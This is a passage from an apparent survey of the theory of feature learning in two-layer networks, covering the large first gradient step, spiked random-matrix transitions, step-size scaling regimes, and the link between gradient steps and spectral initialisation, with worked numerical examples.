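Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that image data have this structure, because both the labels and most of the variation depend on coarse, low-frequency patterns. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, a two-layer network, random features and NTK models all reached similar accuracy. They then added high-frequency noise to the training and test images, which made the inputs vary more evenly in all directions. The accuracy of the kernel methods fell much faster than the network's. This fits their explanation and shows that the large theoretical gap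 depends partly on the assumption of Gaussian inputs.

On harder image tasks, the gap is visible without added noise. Chizat and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, in both the ordinary and the lazy regime. Test accuracy was lower in the lazy regime, falling from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. But the lazy networks reached only 61% and 55% accuracy on their own training data, which they attribute to a badly conditioned linear problem, so part of the drop is a failure of optimisation. Other researchers had reached 77.4% with a specially designed linearised network and 84.2% with random features.

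The linear approximation also remains useful for networks that have already learned good features. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model happens close to the linearised regime. In fine-tuning, the expansion starts from pretrained weights, so its fixed features already contain information from earlier data, and the argument about random, rotation-invariant features does not apply.

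Since input structure can close the gap, it was an open question whether any advantage of learned features holds under every input distribution. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, proved that one does, using another two-stage procedure. It first takes one step on the hidden layer, using only the sign of each gradient entry and adding noise to the biases while computing the gradient. It then trains the output weights. Each target function takes m³ bits, divided into m known blocks, and gives a positive label if at least one block satisfies its own hidden list of required bit values.

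The network learns these functions under any input distribution in time exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))), where ε is the permitted error rate. A fixed feature map needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0, for linear classifiers on it to represent all of these functions. The learning time is still more than polynomial in the number of bits, and Barzilai's network has the division into blocks built in. The separation also appears only at very large m. If we ignore the constants and ε, m^(2/3) log² m drops below m only when m passes roughly 20 million.

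## How large must the first step be?

In Algorithm 1, a step size of order √d gives the new weight vectors a length of about one. Much smaller steps also change what a network can learn. Theorists have described the effects of these smaller steps most precisely for the procedure of Ba and colleagues in the proportional regime, where n, d and m grow at the same rate. This procedure keeps the initial weights, so the effect of the learned part of the first layer depends on its size relative to the random part.

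If the target has a linear part, the weight vector of neuron j after the step is, up to a small error,

w_j = w_j⁰ + ημ₁a_jβ.

Here w_j⁰ is the initial vector, with a length of about one, and β is the average of y_i x_i. μ₁ = E[zσ(z)] is the average slope of the activation, and a_j is a random output weight of size about 1/√m. Ba and colleagues define η so that it cancels the extra factor of 1/√m in front of their network. With η = 4, μ₁ = 0.6, m = 1,000 and a β of length 0.94, a typical neuron moves by only about 7% of its length. But all the neurons move along the same line, so their shared movement can stand out in the weight matrix.

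### When the signal becomes visible

A matrix of independent random numbers has no preferred direction, but it still stretches some vectors more than others. The entries of the initial first layer have variance 1/d, so if m = d, its singular values fill the range from 0 to 2, which theorists call the bulk.

We now add a rank-one matrix of strength θ. If θ is below 1, the largest singular value stays at 2, and its singular vector is almost uncorrelated with the added direction. If θ is above 1, the largest singular value is θ + 1/θ, which lies outside the bulk, and its singular vector keeps a fixed correlation with the added direction. This change at θ = 1 is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, after a 2005 paper on covariance matrices. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) traces the idea back to Edwards and Jones.

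Theorem 3 of Ba and colleagues applies this to the first layer after a step whose size η stays constant as the dimensions grow. It uses these quantities:

- μ̄² is the mean square of the target function.
- μ₁∗ is the target's linear Hermite coefficient, so that E[x f(x)] = μ₁∗u for a target f with hidden direction u.
- θ₁ = ημ₁√(μ₁∗² + μ̄²d/n) is the strength of the whole learned term.
- θ₂ = ημ₁μ₁∗ is the strength of the part that lies along u.
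- s₁ is the largest singular value of the updated first layer, and v₁ is its singular vector in input space.

If θ₁ is greater than (m/d)^(1/4), then

s₁ → √((1 + θ₁²)(m/d + θ₁²))/θ₁,

(v₁·u)² → (θ₂²/θ₁²) × (1 − (m/d + θ₁²)/(θ₁²(1 + θ₁²))).

Otherwise, s₁ tends to the edge of the bulk, 1 + √(m/d), and the alignment tends to zero. The first factor in the alignment formula is the squared correlation between β and u, which depends on the number of examples but not on the step size. The second factor measures how well v₁ picks out β among the random weights, and it grows with the step size.

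Suppose μ̄ = 1, μ₁∗ = 0.8, μ₁ = 0.6 (about the value for tanh), n = 4d and m = d. Then θ₁ = 0.6η√(0.64 + 0.25), or about 0.566η, so a spike appears once η exceeds about 1.77. With η = 4, θ₁ is 2.26 and θ₂ is 1.92. Because m = d, the second factor simplifies to 1 − 1/θ₁², and the squared alignment is

(3.69/5.13) × (1 − 1/5.13) ≈ 0.58.

| Step size η | θ₁ | Largest singular value | Squared alignment with u |
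|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 2.71 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 5.66 | 5.84 | 0.70 |

However large the step, the squared alignment can't exceed 0.72 in this example, because β itself contains sampling error. Label noise lowers the limit further. The formula in Theorem 3 has no noise term, but Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, give the squared correlation between β and u as

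ρ² = μ₁∗²/(μ₁∗² + (μ̄² + noise variance) × d/n).

With noise of variance 0.5, the limit in the example falls from 0.72 to 0.63.

A large spike can appear even when the network has not found u. With only n = d/4 examples and η = 4, the largest singular value would be 5.4, twice as large as with n = 4d, but the squared alignment would be only 0.13. Sampling error strengthens the spike by making β longer, but it also turns the spike away from u. If the target has no linear part, β consists entirely of sampling error and contains no information about u, yet a big enough step still produces a spike. Moniri and Hassani observed one such spike in the first layer after the first step, using the target H₃(u·x) with 40,000 examples in 14,000 dimensions.

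Ba and colleagues conjectured that the table of neuron outputs on new data goes through a similar transition. In *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) characterise the spike in these outputs and its alignment with the labels. They restrict the activation to functions whose average second derivative is zero, such as tanh. Other activations can produce spikes at random initialization, even when neither the data nor the weights contain a signal.

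A spike can also disappear later in training. Coeurdoux and colleagues study a linear model trained continuously on noisy data in which some input directions vary much more than others. The model learns the signal quickly along the high-variance directions, while the low-variance ones keep adding noise. For signals of intermediate strength, a spike emerges from the bulk and later returns to it. They find that the spike does not return to the bulk when all directions have the same variance, as in the Gaussian inputs considered here.

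### Why a constant step leaves the network linear

For a neuron with a weight vector of length one, the activation splits into two parts:

σ(w·x) = μ₁(w·x) + σ⊥(w·x).

The second part is uncorrelated with every linear function of x and has mean square μ₂² = E[σ(z)²] − μ₁². For an odd activation, the lowest term in σ⊥ has degree three. Two random weight vectors have an inner product of about 1/√d, so the nonlinear parts of their neurons have a correlation of at most about d^(−3/2), or 0.001 in 100 dimensions. In the input to the head, these nonlinear parts act like separate noise in each neuron.

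Gaussian equivalence makes this precise. In the proportional regime, ridge regression on the neuron outputs has the same limiting test error as ridge regression on the features

μ₁(w_j·x) + μ₂z_j,

where the z_j are independent standard Gaussian variables that have nothing to do with x. Earlier work had proved this for random first layers. Ba and colleagues prove that it still holds after any fixed number of steps of constant size, for odd activations and a head fitted to fresh data. Such a step adds only about 1/m to the inner product of two weight vectors, so the neurons remain almost perpendicular to one another.

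A weighted sum of the equivalent features is a linear function of x plus noise. So after a constant step, the network can't have a lower error than the best linear predictor. In the example, the network's error is at least 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, whatever the values of n/d and m/d.

Within that limit, Theorem 7 of Ba and colleagues shows that the step lowers the test error whenever η, μ₁ and μ₁∗ are all nonzero. This holds even without a visible spike. With η = 1, the example is below the threshold and v₁ has no alignment with u, but the error still falls because ridge regression can use the labels to combine the neurons. If the new head copied the old output weights a_j, the learned parts of the neurons would add up to a vector of length 0.57 along β, while the random parts would partly cancel and leave a vector of length about one. The threshold therefore marks only where an observer can detect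 the learned direction from the weights alone.

The gain from the step depends on the amount of data and the width. Ba and colleagues show that the gain increases with η in the limit of large n/d. The gain tends to zero as m/d grows with n/d fixed. They suggest this is because a very wide random features model already has a lower error, leaving less for the step to improve.

### What a step of order √m changes

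With η of order √m, the movement of each neuron is comparable to its initial length. If n/d is large enough for β to lie almost along u, the new weight vectors are approximately

w_j = w_j⁰ + κ_j u,

where κ_j is a random number of ordinary size that is proportional to a_j. Many pairs of neurons now have a large inner product, so their nonlinear parts no longer act as separate noise. Steps larger still would overwhelm the initial weights, and the inputs to the activation would grow without limit as the network got wider.

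Write z for u·x. The input to neuron j is then κ_j z + ξ_j, where ξ_j = w_j⁰·x is roughly a standard Gaussian variable that differs from neuron to neuron. If the head averages many neurons with nearly the same κ, the variation in ξ cancels out and leaves

E_ξ[σ(κz + ξ)],

a smoothed copy of the activation, and a nonlinear function of z. Ba and colleagues define τ∗ as the smallest mean squared difference between the target and such a smoothed activation, over all values of κ. The exact multiple of √m doesn't matter, because the random output weights give the neurons many different values of κ, and the head can select those it needs.

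They then prove that, for a bounded activation and a suitable ridge penalty, the test error is at most

10τ∗ + C(√(τ∗d/n) + d/n)

once n/d exceeds some constant, where C is another constant. The best case is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve, used as both activation and target. Smoothing erf(κz) with a standard Gaussian gives erf(κz/√3), so κ = √3 reproduces the target exactly and τ∗ is zero. The error bound then falls in proportion to d/n, whereas after a constant step the error can't fall below the variance of the nonlinear part. When tanh is both activation and target, the error also drops below that limit, though the proof does not show that it falls to zero.

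Ba and colleagues warn that they obtain this advantage only for pairs of activation and target with a small τ∗, and that other cases probably need more than one step. One reason is that their network has no biases, so with an odd activation such as tanh its output always satisfies f(−x) = −f(x). However large the step, this network can't fit the quadratic term in the target z + (z² − 1)/√2, and that term accounts for half of the target's variance. Algorithm 1 avoids this problem by redrawing the biases.

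### Between a constant and √m

Ba and colleagues left open what happens at intermediate step sizes. Moniri and colleagues study these by setting η = m^α with α between 0 and 1/2. (They write n^α, which has the same order in the proportional regime.) They find that the network becomes nonlinear in stages, with powers of β·x appearing one after another as α grows.

The argument compares the sizes of matrices. In the polynomial expansion of the activation, the shift in a neuron's input produces a term of degree k equal to a constant times

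η^k a_j^k (β·x)^k.

For n new inputs and m neurons, these terms form a rank-one matrix, with one factor for the inputs and one for the neurons. The input factor has length of order √n. Each entry of the neuron factor is about m^(−k/2), so its length is of order m^((1−k)/2). The whole matrix therefore has a size of about

√n × m^(kα − (k−1)/2).

The neuron outputs of the random first layer form a matrix whose largest singular value is of order √n. The degree-k term stands out from this matrix when the power of m is positive, which means α > (k−1)/(2k), and the activation has a non-zero Hermite coefficient of degree k. For degrees one to four, the thresholds for α are 0, 1/4, 1/3 and 3/8.

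| New feature | α must exceed | Step size at the threshold, m = 1,000 | Step size at the threshold, m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β·x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (β·x)² | 1/4 | 5.6 | 32 |
| (β·x)³ | 1/3 | 10 | 100 |
| (β·x)⁴ | 3/8 | 13 | 178 |

These spikes are in the table of neuron outputs. The gradient step adds only one spike to the first-layer weight matrix, because the learned part of the weights still has rank one. The features that a larger step adds are all nonlinear functions of β·x, so they introduce no new directions.

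For example, with the earlier target (u₁·x)³ + (u₂·x)³ and unlimited data, β lies halfway between u₁ and u₂. The nonlinear part of the target is H₃(u₁·x) + H₃(u₂·x), and no function of β·x can explain more than a quarter of that part's variance.

Moniri and colleagues also calculate how much the new features reduce the test error. In the limit, the error stays constant while α lies between two thresholds and changes only when α crosses one. Crossing 1/4 lowers it by

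ρ⁴c₂²Γ₂,

where c₂ is the target's quadratic Hermite coefficient, ρ² is the squared correlation between β and u, and Γ₂ does not depend on the target. The factor ρ⁴ appears because the network learns a function of β·x rather than u·x. In the worked example, without noise, ρ² is 0.72 and ρ⁴ is 0.52. If the target has no linear part, ρ is zero, and no step size in this range improves on random features.

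Moniri and colleagues tested whether the network learns the quadratic part by comparing two sets of labels, H₁(u·x) plus noise of variance one and H₁(u·x) + H₂(u·x)/√2 without noise. Both have the same linear part and the same total variance, so β is equally accurate for each. With 1,000 examples, 500 neurons and 300 dimensions, the errors fell together for α below 1/4 and separated between 1/4 and 1/3, as the theory predicts. At this size, though, the thresholds for degrees two to four correspond to step sizes of only about 6, 10 and 13, so sharp jumps would need much larger networks. They also note that the errors can approach their limits slowly.

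### Exact error curves at the largest scaling

As α approaches 1/2, the number of spikes grows without limit, so a finite list of powers can no longer describe the network. Cui and colleagues handle this case by replacing the trained network with a spiked random features model. Its first layer is a random matrix plus a rank-one matrix, and only its head is trained. They choose three numbers to match the network after its step: the variance of the random part, the strength of the spike and the spike's correlation with u. This correlation has the same form as ρ, with the number of examples used for the first step in place of n. (They write the step size as order d rather than √m, because their η does not absorb the factor in front of the network.)

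The random part needs its own variance because at α = 1/2 the errors in the rank-one approximation of the gradient are comparable in size to the initial weights, while at smaller step sizes they are negligible relative to those weights. Moniri and Hassani describe these errors as acting essentially like extra independent noise in the weights.

Ordinary Gaussian equivalence fails for this model, but Cui and colleagues find that a conditional version holds. Let κ now stand for the component of the input along the spike. For a given value of κ, the neuron outputs behave like

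μ₀(κ) + μ₁(κ)(w_j·x) + μ₂(κ)z_j,

where w_j is the random part of the weights and z_j is independent noise. The three coefficients were constants before the step and now depend on κ. The first, μ₀(κ), is the same smoothed activation as in the argument of Ba and colleagues. The head can therefore build nonlinear functions of κ, but it can still use only linear functions of the other directions.

From this description, they derived a set of equations whose solution gives the exact limiting test error. They checked the predictions against two-layer networks in 2,000 dimensions, with tanh neurons and a step size equal to d in their convention. One target was tanh(u·x), with a ridge penalty of 0.01, and the other was sin(u·x), with a penalty of 0.1. They varied the number of examples in both stages and averaged each point over five runs. The simulated errors lay close to the predicted curves.

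For the sine target, the best linear predictor has an error of about 0.064, compared with a total variance of 0.43. The random features model's error stayed well above that level, while networks with a trained first layer could get below it. Using more examples in the first step lowered the error further by improving the spike's alignment with u. In a separate test of the spiked model, even a weak spike of strength 0.2 gave a noticeably lower error than no spike.

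These curves assume that all the initial output weights are equal, so every neuron receives the same shift along the spike. Even with perfect alignment, the network can then fit the target only with a combination of two functions, μ₀(κ) and κμ₁(κ). For most targets, some error remains however much data the first step uses. If the initial output weights take k different values, the neurons receive k different shifts and the number of available functions generally rises to 2k. With enough different values, the network can approximate a large class of functions. The limitation that Ba and colleagues warn about is therefore less severe when the weights vary, because their bound compares the target with a smoothed activation at a single value of κ. Varying the weights does not help an odd activation fit an even function.

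Cui and colleagues derived their equations with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (Dandi, Pesce and colleagues, 2024) later proved the error formulas under stronger conditions. The proof requires the number of examples in the first step to grow at least as fast as d^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, so that β lines up with u in the limit. When that number is only proportional to d, as in the simulations, the random part of the weights has correlations that the spiked model leaves out. The close match with real networks suggests that these correlations have little effect on the test error in the cases tried.

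At intermediate step sizes, the spectrum of the matrix of neuron outputs keeps its original bulk and gains a few spikes. The proof also shows that at the largest step-size scaling, the bulk changes shape and the tails of the spectrum change with it, so looking only for isolated spikes would miss part of the effect.

### The step as a change of kernel

Another way to describe the updated network is through the kernel that its neurons define. *How does feature learning reshape the function space?* studies steps from constant size up to, but not including, order √m. For large d, it shows that the kernel after the step is close to

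k₁(x, x′) = k₀(Γ^(1/2)x, Γ^(1/2)x′), with Γ = A I + B uuᵀ.

Here k₀ is the original random features kernel, and A and B are positive numbers. The new kernel is the old one applied to inputs stretched along u. In the worked example with η = 4, A is close to 1 and B is about 3.7, so the component along u is stretched by a factor of about 2.2 relative to the others. B grows with the square of the step size.

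Kernels need fewer examples when the inputs vary more along useful directions, and here the gradient step uses the labels to create that extra variation. For ReLU neurons, the change mainly affects the linear functions and the kernel's leading eigenfunction. Before the step, that eigenfunction depends only on the length of x, and afterwards it also contains a quadratic function of u·x.

The formula for Γ averages over possible training sets for the first step. In a single trained network, the stretch is along β, which includes sampling error. The averaged kernel spreads that error evenly over all directions, which makes the learned direction look more accurate than it is in any one network. The difference is substantial when n = 4d, as in the example, because the squared correlation between β and u is only 0.72.

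## Is the first step a form of spectral initialisation?

Decades before theorists analysed the first gradient step, statisticians estimated a hidden direction u by building a matrix from the inputs and labels and computing its leading eigenvector. Spectral initialisation uses this estimate as the starting point for gradient descent or another iterative algorithm. The first gradient step is closely related to the spectral method, because its quadratic part is one round of a standard procedure for computing that eigenvector. However, one gradient step needs about d² examples to find a quadratic signal, whereas a spectral estimate can find it with about d.

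### How a spectral estimate works

The method starts with a function ψ that transforms the labels, and forms the matrix

M = (1/n) Σ ψ(y_i) x_i x_iᵀ.

The estimate of u is the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue. For r hidden directions, it is the top r eigenvectors.

To see why this works, suppose the label is (u·x)², and let ψ(y) be 1 when y is above 2 and 0 otherwise. About 84% of the examples then drop out of M, leaving the inputs that lie far along u in either direction. Their variance along u is about 3.6, compared with 1 in every perpendicular direction. Computing the leading eigenvector of M is therefore much like running principal component analysis on these inputs, and the first component lies close to u.

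For a general ψ and one hidden direction, write z for u·x. With infinitely many examples, M becomes

E[ψ(y)] I + E[ψ(y)(z² − 1)] uuᵀ.

The first term is the same in every direction. The second distinguishes u from the other directions whenever the transformed label is correlated with z² − 1. The eigenvalue of u is the largest if this correlation is positive and the smallest if it is negative. With centred labels and ψ(y) = y, the matrix is the average Hessian H, and the method is Li's principal Hessian directions. *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli, 2025) traces spectral estimators back to Li's 1992 paper, which studied a fixed d and a growing number of examples.

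If the labels are left unchanged and n is only proportional to d, a few very large labels can produce leading eigenvectors that have little to do with u. This happens because a single example contributes an eigenvalue of about y_i d/n along its own input x_i. Users therefore often cap or discard large labels.

Transforming the labels can also reveal a signal where the original labels give none. For the target H₄(u·x), the label is uncorrelated with z² − 1, so H is zero. The largest labels come from inputs with large |z|, and their positive contribution exactly cancels the negative contribution from inputs with moderate |z|. Capping the labels prevents this cancellation, so u appears in M. The generative exponent of a target is the lowest Hermite degree at which some transformation of the labels reveals a signal. For H₄ it is 2, although the information exponent is 4.

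### From phase retrieval to several directions

Much of the theory comes from phase retrieval, in which a detector records the strength of a measurement but not its sign or phase. With real numbers, the label is |u·x| or its square, so the problem is equivalent to learning the example target (u·x)² − 1. *Learning single index model with gradient descent* (Chen and Shen, 2025) recounts that early methods turned phase retrieval into a convex problem over matrices, which took too much computation for large datasets. Gradient descent on the original squared loss takes much less. That loss is not convex, but with enough data, gradient descent converges to the true direction if it starts close enough, and a spectral estimate provides such a starting point.

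Later work found the exact number of examples needed for weak recovery. For a single hidden direction with no linear signal, even after a transformation of the labels, the lowest possible ratio n/d for a spectral method is

1 / E[(E[z² | y] − 1)²],

where E[z² | y] is the average of z² over inputs with label y. In noiseless phase retrieval, the label determines z² exactly, so the denominator is E[(z² − 1)²] = 2 and the threshold is n = d/2. In 100 dimensions that is 50 examples, compared with about 10,000 for one gradient step. But the threshold only marks where the correlation with u rises above zero for large d, and an accurate estimate takes several times more data.

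The transformation that reaches this threshold is based on 1 − 1/E[z² | y], which is 1 − 1/(u·x)² for phase retrieval. It gives large negative weights to examples whose labels are close to zero. Those inputs are nearly perpendicular to u, so the negative weights lower the eigenvalues in every direction except u. Using this formula requires knowing how the labels depend on z.

Several hidden directions make the problem harder. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*, sort directions into three kinds according to how hard they are for first-order methods, a class that includes gradient descent:

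- Trivial directions take one iteration at any fixed ratio n/d. They have a linear signal, possibly after a transformation of the labels.
- Easy directions require n/d to exceed a threshold. From a random start, Troiani and colleagues expect them to take about log d iterations, which their simulations support.
- Hard directions cannot be learned with n proportional to d. For the label sign(x₁x₂x₃), for example, knowing the label says nothing about the average of x₁² or x₁x₂, so no matrix of the form M contains a signal.

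They derived the threshold for easy directions from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm provably optimal among first-order methods. Their analysis assumed the algorithm starts with a tiny amount of information about the hidden directions. In *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025) proposed a spectral method that needs no such information. They obtained it by approximating message passing near its uninformative starting point, where each iteration is roughly a multiplication by a fixed matrix. Repeating the multiplication leads to that matrix's top eigenvector.

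Their method replaces each number ψ(y_i) with a small matrix. This can help when, for example, the label is x₁/x₂. Each label value then determines a line through the origin of the hidden plane, and the projected input must lie on that line. A matrix weight can favour a different direction for each label value, while a numerical weight can only increase or decrease an example's influence. For this target, the formula of Kovačević and colleagues for numerical weights gives a threshold of 2d examples, and the formula for matrix weights gives d.

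Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, proved that the matrix-weighted method reaches the message-passing threshold in general, as Defilippis and colleagues had conjectured. They also showed that no bounded matrix weights of any fixed size can do better. Their proof requires the average of (v·x)² given the label to stay above some positive constant for every unit vector v in the hidden subspace. The noiseless ratio x₁/x₂ violates this condition, so the figure of d examples comes from applying their formula to a case the theorem doesn't cover. Their threshold is for recovering some part of the hidden subspace, not all of it.

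### The gradient step as one round of power iteration

Power iteration is a simple way to compute a leading eigenvector of a matrix M. It starts with a random vector w and repeatedly replaces w with Mw, usually rescaling it each time. Each round multiplies the component of w along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so after enough rounds the component with the largest absolute eigenvalue dominates.

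The first gradient contains the same multiplication. Consider a neuron with a smooth activation and small weights. Near zero, the slope of the activation is approximately

σ′(w·x) ≈ σ′(0) + σ″(0)(w·x).

Substituting this into the gradient at initialization, where the network's output is zero, gives

−∇L ≈ 2a_j [σ′(0) (1/n) Σ y_i x_i + σ″(0) (1/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ w].

The first sum is the linear estimator β, which is (1/n)Xᵀy when the rows of X are the inputs. The second sum is Mw with ψ(y) = y. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2026) derives the same two terms for each layer of a deep network trained one layer at a time from very small weights.

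A ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so this expansion doesn't apply to it directly. The Hermite expansion gives the same result on average, because Hw/√(2π) is a multiple of the population version of Mw. Algorithm 1 discards the old weights, so each new weight vector is a multiple of one power-iteration update, plus sampling error and smaller terms that come from the shape of the ReLU.

Whether the first step is a form of spectral initialisation depends on which part of the target guides it. In the procedure of Ba and colleagues, the step adds the linear estimator to every neuron and uses no eigenvector. In Algorithm 1, the step performs only the first round of a spectral computation.

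Without weight decay, repeated small steps filter more gently. Dandi and colleagues show that if the linear term is absent, a neuron's weights after time t are approximately exp(cMt)w, where the sign of c varies from neuron to neuron. This amplifies the directions with positive eigenvalues in some neurons and those with negative eigenvalues in others. Across the layer, the directions with the largest absolute eigenvalues are amplified most.

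The same process can be described through the curvature of the loss. When the weights are tiny and σ′(0) = 0, the loss depends on one neuron's weights through a term proportional to −a_j wᵀMw, so an eigenvector of M is a direction in which the loss curves strongly. In a related result, Montanari and Wang find that in networks with a fixed number of neurons and n proportional to d, gradient descent first learns the directions of large gradients, then follows directions of negative curvature once those gradients shrink. The second phase succeeds only above a certain value of n/d, where the matrix of second derivatives goes through a phase transition.

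The idea that training from small weights imitates a spectral method predates the 2022 analysis. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021), in *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, studied how gradient descent recovers a low-rank matrix from linear measurements. They showed that its first few iterations behave like power iteration on the matrix commonly used for spectral initialisation in that problem.

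### Why repeating the round saves data

The matrix M contains enough information to find u once n is a moderate multiple of d. Its sampling error has an operator norm of about √(d/n), while the eigenvalue for u doesn't shrink with the dimension. For the example target scaled to variance one, with d = 100 and n = 1,000, the eigenvalue for u is about 1.4 and most of the others are below 0.6 in absolute value.

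Multiplying once makes poor use of this gap because the random vector w has only a small component along u. The extra factor of d in the one-step count comes entirely from this random start.

Each further round multiplies the signal by a constant and the error by another factor of about √(d/n). A rough calculation for the example, starting from a correlation of 0.1 and using the same 1,000 examples each time, gives correlations with u of about 0.4 after one round, 0.7 after two and 0.8 after three. The eigenvector itself has a correlation of nearly 0.9. (One step with a ReLU reaches only about 0.3, because the slope of a ReLU depends on the sign of w·x and not on its size.)

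Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem about training the first layer of a network for T steps. After T rounds, the signal is of order 1/√d and the error is of order (d/n)^(T/2). Setting them equal gives

n = d^(1+1/T).

| Rounds T | Exponent | Examples, d = 100 | Examples, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 460 | 215,000 |
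| 10 | 1.1 | 160 | 25,000 |

These figures leave out constants and logarithms. Most of the saving comes from the second round. With T = 1, the number of examples is d², as in the result of Damian and colleagues.

Several assumptions keep the training close to power iteration. The activation has zero slope at zero, so the linear estimator drops out of the gradient and doesn't need to be subtracted from the labels. The initial weight vectors must also be extremely short, with length at most about 10⁻¹¹ for 100 neurons, 100 dimensions and 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. This keeps the network's output near zero throughout the first stage, so the errors barely change and the neurons hardly affect one another. Weight decay cancels the old weights at every step, and a much larger final step brings the new weights to an ordinary size.

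The target must also have a quadratic signal in every hidden direction, so that the population version of M has rank r. This excludes staircase targets, in which some directions become detectable only after the network has learned others. Zhang and colleagues call the quadratic-signal requirement their only substantial assumption, and say it is unclear how to remove it within their framework.

### Why too many rounds are harmful

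If there is one hidden direction, extra rounds of power iteration only improve the estimate, but if there are several, they eventually align every neuron with the strongest one. For the target x₁² + x₂²/2, the signal eigenvalues differ by a factor of two, so each round halves the ratio of a neuron's component along u₂ to its component along u₁. Ten rounds shrink this ratio by a factor of about a thousand. The neurons are then almost parallel, and the head can't easily recover the part of the target that depends on x₂.

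A spectral method avoids this problem by computing several eigenvectors and keeping them perpendicular to one another. The neurons have no such constraint, so Zhang and colleagues stop the first stage early. Their theorem requires n to be at least about

d log d · T²κ^(2T) + d^(1+1/T) κ²,

where κ is the ratio of the largest signal eigenvalue to the smallest. The second term falls as T grows, because more rounds suppress more noise. The first rises, because the weakest direction becomes harder to separate from errors in the stronger ones. Balancing the two gives an optimal T of order √(log d / log κ).

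The table evaluates this expression for κ = 2, with the unknown constants set to one.

| Rounds T | d = 100 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,000 | 4,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 33,000 | 4,900,000,000 |
| 3 | 267,000 | 8,400,000,000 |
| 5 | 11,800,000 | 354,000,000,000 |

In 100 dimensions, a second round hardly improves the bound on the number of examples needed, and more than two rounds make it worse. In a million dimensions, a second round reduces the bound by a factor of about 800. These are upper bounds, so real training may need far fewer examples.

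Zhang and colleagues describe their result as near the information-theoretic limit because the exponent of d tends to 1 as d grows, but the convergence is very slow. At their choice of T, the exponent is 1 + 2√(log κ / log d), ignoring logarithmic factors. For κ = 2, it is about 1.45 when d is one million and falls to 1.1 only when d is around 10¹²⁰.

### The loss function can transform the labels

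In a spectral method someone has to choose ψ, whereas in a network the loss function determines it. The network's output is zero at initialization, so each example enters the gradient through the derivative of the loss at zero. For the squared loss, this derivative is proportional to the label. For the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, it is proportional to the label up to a cap and constant beyond that. Changing the loss from squared to Huber therefore has the same effect on M as capping the labels.

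Zhang and colleagues tested this on a scaled version of the target H₄(x₁) + H₄(x₂), for which H is zero. They trained networks with four neurons and a cosine activation in 200, 300 and 500 dimensions, and measured the best correlation between any neuron and either hidden direction. With the squared loss, this correlation stayed near zero even at n = 80d. With the Huber loss, it rose from near zero to near one at around n = 20d in all three dimensions.

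The threshold is similar in each dimension, which is good evidence that the required number of examples grows in proportion to d. But the measure records only the best neuron and the nearer of the two directions, so a network could score close to 1 after finding only one direction. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the role of the loss than for the recovery of the full subspace.

### Starting gradient descent from a spectral estimate

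Another approach is to compute the spectral estimate explicitly and then run gradient descent from it. Chen and Shen analyse this for a single hidden direction with n proportional to d. Their algorithm adjusts one vector instead of a network, and the loss usually requires knowing how the labels depend on u·x.

The main advantage of a spectral start is that gradient descent needs fewer steps. From a random start, gradient descent typically takes on the order of log n steps to align with u. A successful spectral start already has a correlation with u that doesn't shrink with the dimension. If it is also in the well-behaved region, gradient descent needs only a constant number of steps to reach any fixed accuracy.

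Chen and Shen use dynamical mean-field theory, which replaces the high-dimensional training process with equations for a few random variables. The theory describes any fixed number of steps exactly in the limit of large d, but it can't follow training from a random start when the number of steps needed to escape it grows with d. With a spectral start, the equations apply from the first step. But a spectral start depends on the same data as the gradients, so they had to extend the existing proof to cover this dependence.

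They also characterise where gradient descent ends up, provided that it enters a well-behaved region after a constant number of steps and stays there. They verify this condition for noiseless phase retrieval with a regularised squared loss and enough data. These results show the benefit of a good starting point, but they don't explain how a network could find one by itself. Zhang and colleagues address that question using only a random start, but the number of steps required grows with d.

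### Has the network only rediscovered a classical estimator?

Damian and colleagues originally contrasted their result with spectral methods. They noted that Chen and Meka's 2020 algorithm learns polynomials of a few hidden directions with a number of examples proportional to d, but that it "requires a clever spectral initialization" and is not a form of gradient descent. The later work makes the contrast look smaller, since Algorithm 1 performs one round of a spectral method and needs more data because it stops after that round.

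| | One step (Algorithm 1) | T steps (Zhang and colleagues) | Spectral method, simple ψ | Spectral method, optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed beforehand | a suitable step size | step size and stopping time | number of eigenvectors | how labels depend on the hidden projections |
| Examples, quadratic signal | d² | d^(1+1/T) | order d | order d, with the smallest constant |
| Passes over the data | 1 | T | about log d | about log d |
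| Directions found | all, if H has rank r | all, if training stops in time | those whose eigenvalues stand out | at least one above the threshold |
| Treatment of labels | subtract mean and linear part | derivative of the loss | chosen by the user | derived from the model |

The single step has few advantages over the eigenvector method for estimating u from Gaussian data. The eigenvector method needs fewer examples, and its extra passes add little computation because each one covers a much smaller dataset. In 100 dimensions, if it makes ten passes over 1,000 examples, it processes as many examples as the single step does in one pass over 10,000. It also updates only a few vectors instead of a whole layer of neurons.

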